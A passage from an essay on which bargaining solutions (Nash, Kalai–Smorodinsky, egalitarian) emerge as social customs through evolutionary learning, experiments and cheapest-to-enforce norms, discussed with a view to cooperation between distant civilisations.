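| | Mistakes in either direction | Only mistakes that ask for more |
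|---|---|---|
| All mistakes equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
| Costly mistakes less likely | "Logit" solution | Egalitarian |

If agents only ask for more, nobody mistakenly offers the other side its maximum. The danger then comes from small steps again, which leads back to the Nash solution.

If mistakes that lose more utility are also rarer, the group with the lower payoff departs from the custom more often, because its members lose less when a deal fails. The most secure custom is then the egalitarian solution, which gives the worse-off group as much as possible. This solution needs a common scale for utility, which this model derives from behaviour. A unit of utility counts the same for both groups if losing it discourages mistakes equally. Agents who share a society might reveal such a scale over time, but distant agents cannot observe one another's mistakes.

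The "logit" solution was new, and under it a player can get less when her maximum payoff rises. If Carol and Dan have a straight frontier on which each could get at most 1, both receive 0.5. If Carol's maximum rises to 1.1, her payoff *falls* to about 0.47, because the higher maximum makes her side easier to tempt away from customs that suit it. Simple learning can therefore lead to terms that hardly anyone would choose using axioms.

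In the claims game, the kind of mistake assumed matters less. Hwang and colleagues report that three of the four combinations lead to the Nash solution, and the fourth leads to a more equal outcome.

To find out how people err, the researchers had 100 students in Hong Kong play a contract game with five possible contracts. Each of the five sessions had ten students in each position and lasted 200 rounds. Students saw their own payoffs and what the other group had just chosen, but not the other group's payoffs. More than 90% of their choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 that were not, 83% fitted the pattern of asking for more. Students departed from best replies more often when they had less to lose.

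Hwang and colleagues infer from this that the egalitarian solution is the most likely of the four to last in such a game. This is an extrapolation from the theory, because only one session settled on the egalitarian contract, while three settled on the Nash contract and one on the Kalai–Smorodinsky contract. Three pilot sessions, in which students could see both sides' payoffs, all settled on the egalitarian contract within a few rounds. The researchers attribute this to norms the students already had.

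The long run may also be too long to matter. Suppose ten agents out of thirty have to err at the same time to upset a custom, and each errs 1% of the time. The chance of this is about one in four trillion per round, and lower if they all have to make the same mistake. A civilisation could therefore spend its entire history with a custom that is not stochastically stable. If its early customs were accidental, we could infer little from them about customs elsewhere.

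### Learning from experience

Agents can also reach a custom without waiting for rare mistakes. In *Learning Bargaining Conventions*, Vanderschraaf (2018) examines agents who use past experience to predict what others will do, and finds that they can learn to follow many different conventions for the same problem. Separate populations that learn this way may therefore settle on different terms.

Vanderschraaf thinks that equal shares of the good and equal gains in utility can nevertheless both become focal conventions. When the two differ, he finds that equal gains tend to prevail. Carol and Dan's problem could arise from dividing a good that would be worth 12 to Carol if she got all of it and 6 to Dan if he could use all of it, but he can use at most two thirds. Equal shares would then give them (6, 3), which is also the Nash solution. Equal gains would give them (4, 4), with Carol getting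 only a third of the good.

The gap can be much larger. In a problem that the philosopher Richard Braithwaite introduced in the 1950s, two people, whom Vanderschraaf calls Claudia and Laura, divide their time between an arrangement that suits Claudia and one that suits Laura. Claudia gets her way about 7% of the time (1/14) under the Nash solution and about 37% of the time (16/43) under Braithwaite's own solution, which equalises gains.

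Vanderschraaf takes his results as support for comparing utilities between people when judging what is fair, but the results do not provide a scale for the comparison. Howard Raiffa also proposed equal gains for problems of this kind, but he scaled the payoffs differently from Braithwaite and so reached different terms. Two civilisations could likewise both learn to equalise gains and still disagree about which gains are equal.

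Bruner (2020), in *Nash, bargaining and evolution*, reaches a conclusion more favourable to Nash. He criticises evolutionary work on fairness for concentrating on simple windfalls and people in identical positions, and he finds a strong tendency towards the Nash solution in more complicated settings. He also finds that the outcome depends on whether the feasible set is *comprehensive*, meaning that agents can freely discard part of what they could have had. This condition affects which claims agents can make and therefore what they can learn, though theorists often treat it as a technical detail.

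Some earlier evidence for the Nash solution is ambiguous. The philosopher Brian Skyrms tested it against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in an evolutionary model, but Vanderschraaf points out that the Nash terms in the problem Skyrms used were also the egalitarian ones. A population that reached those terms could have been moving towards either the Nash or the egalitarian solution. Nydegger and Owen's experiment on dividing a dollar had the same weakness.

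These models support the Nash solution often enough to make it a serious candidate for a common custom, but they don't show that most civilisations would arrive at it. Using them for ECL would also require knowing which kinds of bargaining problem and which ways of learning are typical elsewhere.

### The cheapest norm to enforce

Societies also support their customs with guilt, disapproval and punishment. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, looks for the terms that need the least support of this kind. In his opening example, two people can make a good worth $1. Before they finish it, either can steal it and sell it for $0.60. If they don't trust each other, each will try to steal it first, and they will never finish it.

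A norm against stealing works if the penalty is at least $0.60 minus the smaller of the two shares. An equal split needs a penalty of only $0.10, while a split of $0.70 and $0.30 needs $0.30. If heavier penalties cost society more, the equal split is the cheapest norm. If stealing costs player 2 an extra $0.05, the cheapest norm gives player 1 $0.525 and player 2 $0.475, because player 1 finds it easier to steal.

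In Tatur's general model, either agent can try to grab more than the norm allows, but the attempt may cause cooperation to break down and leave that agent with nothing. If every attempt carries the same risk, an agent who breaks the norm might as well try to take everything, so the temptation depends on the agent's largest possible gain. The norm that is easiest to sustain is then the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If the risk instead starts at zero and rises with the size of the grab at a constant or increasing rate, deterring small grabs is enough, and the norm that is easiest to sustain is the Nash solution.

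Tatur assumes smoother utilities than Dan's, but the same reasoning applies to Carol and Dan. The table shows how high the risk of breakdown must be to stop both from breaking each norm.

| Norm | Risk needed if it is the same for every attempt | Risk needed for each extra 1% of the good |
|---|---|---|
| Nash (6, 3) | 50% | 2% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (7.2, 2.4) | 40% | 2.5% |

Under the Nash terms, Carol could double her payoff by taking everything, so it would take a risk of at least 50% to deter her. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky terms, a 40% risk deters both her and Dan. When the risk rises with the size of the grab, Dan is harder to deter than Carol under the Kalai–Smorodinsky terms. He has only 40% of the good, so an extra 1% of the good would raise his payoff by 2.5%.

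This resembles the difference between Young's two models. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does well when the main threat to a custom is a leap to an extreme, and the Nash solution when it is a small step. Neither model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives or individual monotonicity, but the models suggest that people might find one axiom or the other natural because of the threats their own customs face.

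Tatur also determines which terms could be the easiest to enforce under at least one system of enforcement. These terms always include the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and an equal split of the money. If both agents have the same attitude to risk, all three coincide and no other terms qualify. Societies with different systems of enforcement would then agree on the terms, though not when attitudes to risk differ.

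Tatur does not model how a society would find the norm that takes the least enforcement, and distant agents cannot punish one another for breaking a norm. His results therefore apply to the customs agents grow up with, which could affect the rules that occur to them later. A civilisation whose sanctions grow with the offence might be used to Nash terms. One that catches large and small breaches equally often, and ends all cooperation with anyone it catches, however small the breach, might be used to Kalai–Smorodinsky terms.
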